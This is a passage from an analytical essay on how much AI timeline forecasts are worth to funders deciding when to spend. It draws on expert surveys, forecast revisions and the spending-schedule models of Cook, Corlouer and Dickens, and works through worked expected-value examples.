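Forethought thinks the best timeline to plan for depends on who is planning. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately may be able to reduce the risk enough on short timelines to make up for the lower value of success. Funders probably have more leverage if AI arrives closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, may have the most leverage if AI takes more than ten years to arrive.

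These estimates are guesses, and the researchers admit they could easily have ranked the timelines differently on another day. If the funder thinks work does three times as much good when AI arrives early, the threshold is only 18%. At 30%, the funder should then choose the fast project without waiting for a new forecast.

A study of leverage might therefore help her more than a new timeline forecast. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that early work does the same amount of good as late work or three times as much. On average, the fast project is worth 78 and the slow one 70, so she chooses the fast one. Finding out which figure is right would be worth 5 to her, because she would switch to the slow project if early and late work turned out to do equal good. The weak timeline forecast would still be worth nothing, but the strong one would be worth 10, so the study would be more useful to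 her than the weak forecast and less useful than the strong one.

The funder can also consider when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which may not be when AI arrives. Governments and companies may make some of these decisions years earlier, and others may come afterwards, when people decide how to use what they have built. Suppose she expects only 20% of the important decisions to come early, although the chance of early arrival is 30%. If early work has three times the leverage, the early period gets a weight of 0.6 and the later period 0.8, so the early period accounts for 43% of the total. That is just above her original threshold of 40%, whereas using the 30% chance of early arrival would have given 56%. A forecast that changes the arrival date matters less to her if it barely changes when people will make those decisions.

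### How far a forecast can move a reasonable reader

The funder would be unwise to adopt any forecaster's number outright, because equally well-informed forecasters disagree and their past errors have been large.

Even the same group of experts can give very different dates. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, from late 2024. The researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked when machines could automate every occupation, the date was 2098. The organisers could not fully explain the 56-year gap. A funder who had read only one of these answers could fall on either side of her threshold, depending on how the question was worded.

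The researchers' date for the first question has also moved earlier with each survey, from 2061 in 2016 to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and most recently 2042. If forecasts keep moving in one direction, the forecasters were probably adjusting too slowly. A reader who notices this should already expect AI earlier than the latest survey's date, and the next survey will then change her forecast less. But she shouldn't be too confident in this adjustment, since only about 10% of the people invited to the 2024 survey replied, and staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

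The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar problem with short-range predictions. In spring 2026, its experts predicted the length of the software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert needs. Their median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. The experts also gave AGI, under the Institute's demanding definition, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, assuming it arrives this century. A funder who thinks their forecasts are too slow can move this date earlier, but she can't work out how far from one bad short-range prediction.

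The slight optimism of company leaders is easier to correct for, since Todd estimates that what they said would happen in six months has usually taken six to 18 months. But their record is short, and leaders who were nearly right about the next product may be wrong about when AI will transform the world.

Suppose the funder's 30% is a simple average of ten forecasters' estimates. If one forecaster moves from 10% to 60%, the average rises by only five points, to 35%, which is no larger than the weak forecast's update. The funder would pass 40% only if several forecasters raised their estimates or she had a good reason to trust one of them more than the others.

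Sometimes several forecasts do move together. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) estimated when AI would be able to replace a leading company's software engineers. It extrapolated the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, how much AI sped up engineers' work, and AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. They also judged that progress was running at about 70 to 90% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario.

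The November revision came less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's findings that AI was speeding up its own development about five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had put the chance of AI taking over AI research before 2029 at only 50%.

The agreement between their three methods was weaker evidence than it appeared, because the same people had chosen the inputs for all of them, and the AI Futures Project had acknowledged that they might have leaned towards values that confirmed their existing views. The episode also shows that new evidence can reasonably change a reader's view substantially within a few months, but a funder could not have obtained METR's measurements by commissioning another opinion.

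When an expert changes his estimate, a funder can work out how strong the new evidence would need to be to justify the change. According to Inc. Russia, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in November, amid a series of scientific results that researchers had produced with AI. His odds rose from 1 to about 1.86. If the funder thinks the evidence is as strong for her question, she would multiply her own odds of 3 to 7 by 1.86, which would raise her estimate from 30% to 44% and lead her to switch to the fast project.

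But she may not know exactly what persuaded Legg, and independent experts had not yet checked many of the results. If she treats the evidence as half as strong (multiplying her odds by the square root of 1.86), her estimate rises only to 37% and she stays with the slow project. She should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If she had read about the scientific results before hearing Legg's new estimate, his estimate might barely change hers.

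### Published estimates

Few researchers have tried to put a number on the value of AI forecasts. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the answers to various questions would change eight forecasters' estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Seven were certified as unusually accurate, and the eighth had a similar record. Each forecaster estimated how likely an event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen. An event scored well if it was reasonably likely and would change the forecaster's estimate of extinction a lot.

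Each score is a percentage of the highest possible value. The best question, which asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, scored 6.34%. The best of the ten popular forecasting questions scored 0.28%, and a popular question about whether machines would match human intelligence scored 0.14%. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the ones the researchers developed from expert interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

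These scores measure changes in belief about extinction, so a question with a low score could still help a funder choose between fast and slow projects. The eight forecasters were also fairly sceptical about extinction, while the more worried experts in the study put greater weight on advances in AI's abilities. But the results suggest that people may learn little about the risks that concern them from the questions they most enjoy forecasting.

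*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how quickly a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risks should spend it. Each year she can spend on research, spend on gaining influence over AI developers, or save and earn a return. Both kinds of spending have diminishing returns, and what they buy can go out of date. The model finds the spending plan that gives the best chance of AGI going well. It scores each plan by multiplying the chance of AGI arriving in each year by the chance of success if it arrives then, and adding up the results with a discount for later years.

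The best spending rate depended heavily on the timeline. The table shows the average share of the endowment to spend each year from 2022 to 2030:

| How hard it is to make AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer thought that donors were spending at most 3% a year. At medium difficulty, the best plan improved on spending a steady 4% a year by about 39% with a median forecast of 2030, 15% with 2040, and 12% with 2050. These gains came from abandoning a plan that was too slow on every timeline, so most of them didn't require a better forecast.

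Two months later, in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) used the model to estimate the value of better timelines directly. He imagined a funder unsure whether to believe a short timeline, with a median of 2027, or a medium one, with a median of 2039. In his summary, a funder who moves from near certainty in the medium timeline to near certainty in the short one gains 40% by changing her plan, and a funder who moves the other way gains 20%. His detailed results give about 20% for the first change and 35% for the second, so the summary may have the two changes reversed.

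Both gains assume that the funder changes her mind completely. If she thinks a forecast has a 5% chance of changing her mind that much, the expected gain from that possibility is at most about 2%. Cook found little or no gain when the funder's confidence in either timeline changed by less than ten percentage points, and very little even from a change between 40% and 60%. This is consistent with the split-budget formula, in which the value of an update is proportional to the square of its size.

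In Cook and Corlouer's model, a late warning is worth much more than most early forecasts. If the funder learned AGI's exact arrival date six months ahead and could spend 10% of her money in that time, her results would improve by 36%. With a year's warning and 20% of the money to spend, they would improve by 56%. A forecast made ten years ahead gives her longer to act but can't be as certain. The 36% and 56% figures are among the less reliable ones, because the model allows spending to have different diminishing returns after the warning. If a user sets different rates of diminishing returns for before and after, the answer can depend on whether they enter the money in dollars or in millions.

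The rest of the model also depends on guesswork. It has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook said he spent as little as five minutes on some of his estimates. The movement's estimated wealth of $32.3 billion included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed the following month. In the model, halving the money reduces the chance of success from about 32% to 22%. For donors in late 2022, this loss probably mattered more than any timeline forecast they could have bought.

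Earlier and later models recommend quite different spending rates. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a model in which the best rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if AGI is likely to arrive soon. Cook and Corlouer's rate for a median AGI arrival date of 2030 is at least five times as high. A funder who is unsure which model to use would therefore not know how much to spend even if they knew when AGI would arrive.

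In *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines*, Dickens (2026) takes a simpler approach to his own donations, assuming that money will stop mattering after AI transforms the world and that he wants to give the same amount every year until then. If he knew he had five years, he would give 20% of his starting wealth each year, and if he knew he had ten, he would give 10%. If the two are equally likely, he splits his money evenly between the two plans, giving 15% a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five. With a more realistic range of dates and a median of seven years, he would begin at about 20% and give less over time.

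A forecast can easily change such a plan. If Dickens's chance of having only five years rose from 50% to 60%, he would give 16% in the first year instead of 15%. On a fund of $1 million, that is an extra $10,000. But the model can't show how much good the change would do, because Dickens assumes that equal yearly giving is best and doesn't calculate how much worse the wrong timing would be.

Investment returns could also matter more than the date. Dickens generally assumes 5% a year after inflation, while a commenter thought 50 to 100% was reasonable for funds that bet on AI. In five years, a dollar would grow to $1.28 at 5% and $7.59 at 50%. Dickens replied that a few years of high returns are a poor reason to expect more of them, but someone who disagreed with him about returns would save far more even if they accepted his timeline.

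Donors who accept the same forecast of 2028 can also disagree about what to do with their money in 2026. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues for spending now, while people still have some control over AI, partly because donations today create more opportunities in the next few years. The philosopher Will MacAskill sees a case for keeping some money until AI is advancing very quickly, though he thinks it often looks best to spend on things that will help donors give more effectively at that point.

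Timelines can also affect charities that have nothing to do with AI. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* compares projects that help people quickly with projects whose benefits take years. When AGI is likely to arrive sooner, the best plan moves money towards the quick projects. But some of that money would go to them anyway, because the funder has already paid for the best slow projects. The post tentatively concludes that neartermist funders should spend slightly faster because of AGI.

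### When small updates are worth paying for

If most new forecasts move a reasonable reader by only a few percentage points, they can still be worth their price to someone with a large budget. Suppose the funder can split her money, and each unit of good in the earlier example is worth 1% of her budget. The value of a forecast then grows in proportion to the budget:

| Budget | Weak forecast | Strong forecast | Perfect forecast |
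|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1,250 | $18,750 | $105,000 |
| $10 million | $12,500 | $187,500 | $1.05 million |
| $100 million | $125,000 | $1.875 million | $10.5 million |

If each forecast costs $50,000, the weak one is worth buying for a budget above $40 million, and the strong one for a budget above about $2.7 million. A funder with $1 million shouldn't pay that much for either, but 40 such funders could share the cost of the weak forecast and together gain as much as one funder with $40 million.

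This works only if funders can adjust how they divide their money. If a funder has to choose a single project, the weak forecast is worth nothing whether she has $1 million or $1 billion. Only money she can still move counts. If she has promised 80% of a $100 million budget to multiyear projects, only $20 million remains, and the weak forecast is worth $25,000.

Changing the split has costs, such as staff time and cancelled grants. Suppose each change costs the $100 million funder $200,000. Acting on the weak forecast would gain her only $125,000, so she should leave the split as it is, and the forecast is again worthless. Under these assumptions, she should change the split only after an update of more than about six percentage points. Other funders can make the calculation harder. If the ideal split applies to the whole field and she controls a tenth of the money, she would have to move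 half her budget to shift the field's split by five points, unless others moved as well.

Finally, she should compare a commissioned forecast with the free ones. If free forecasts have already moved her from 30% to 37%, she should pay only for what a new forecaster might add. That addition may be worth almost nothing, even to a funder with $100 million, if the forecaster works from the same public test results. New measurements like METR's could be worth far more.
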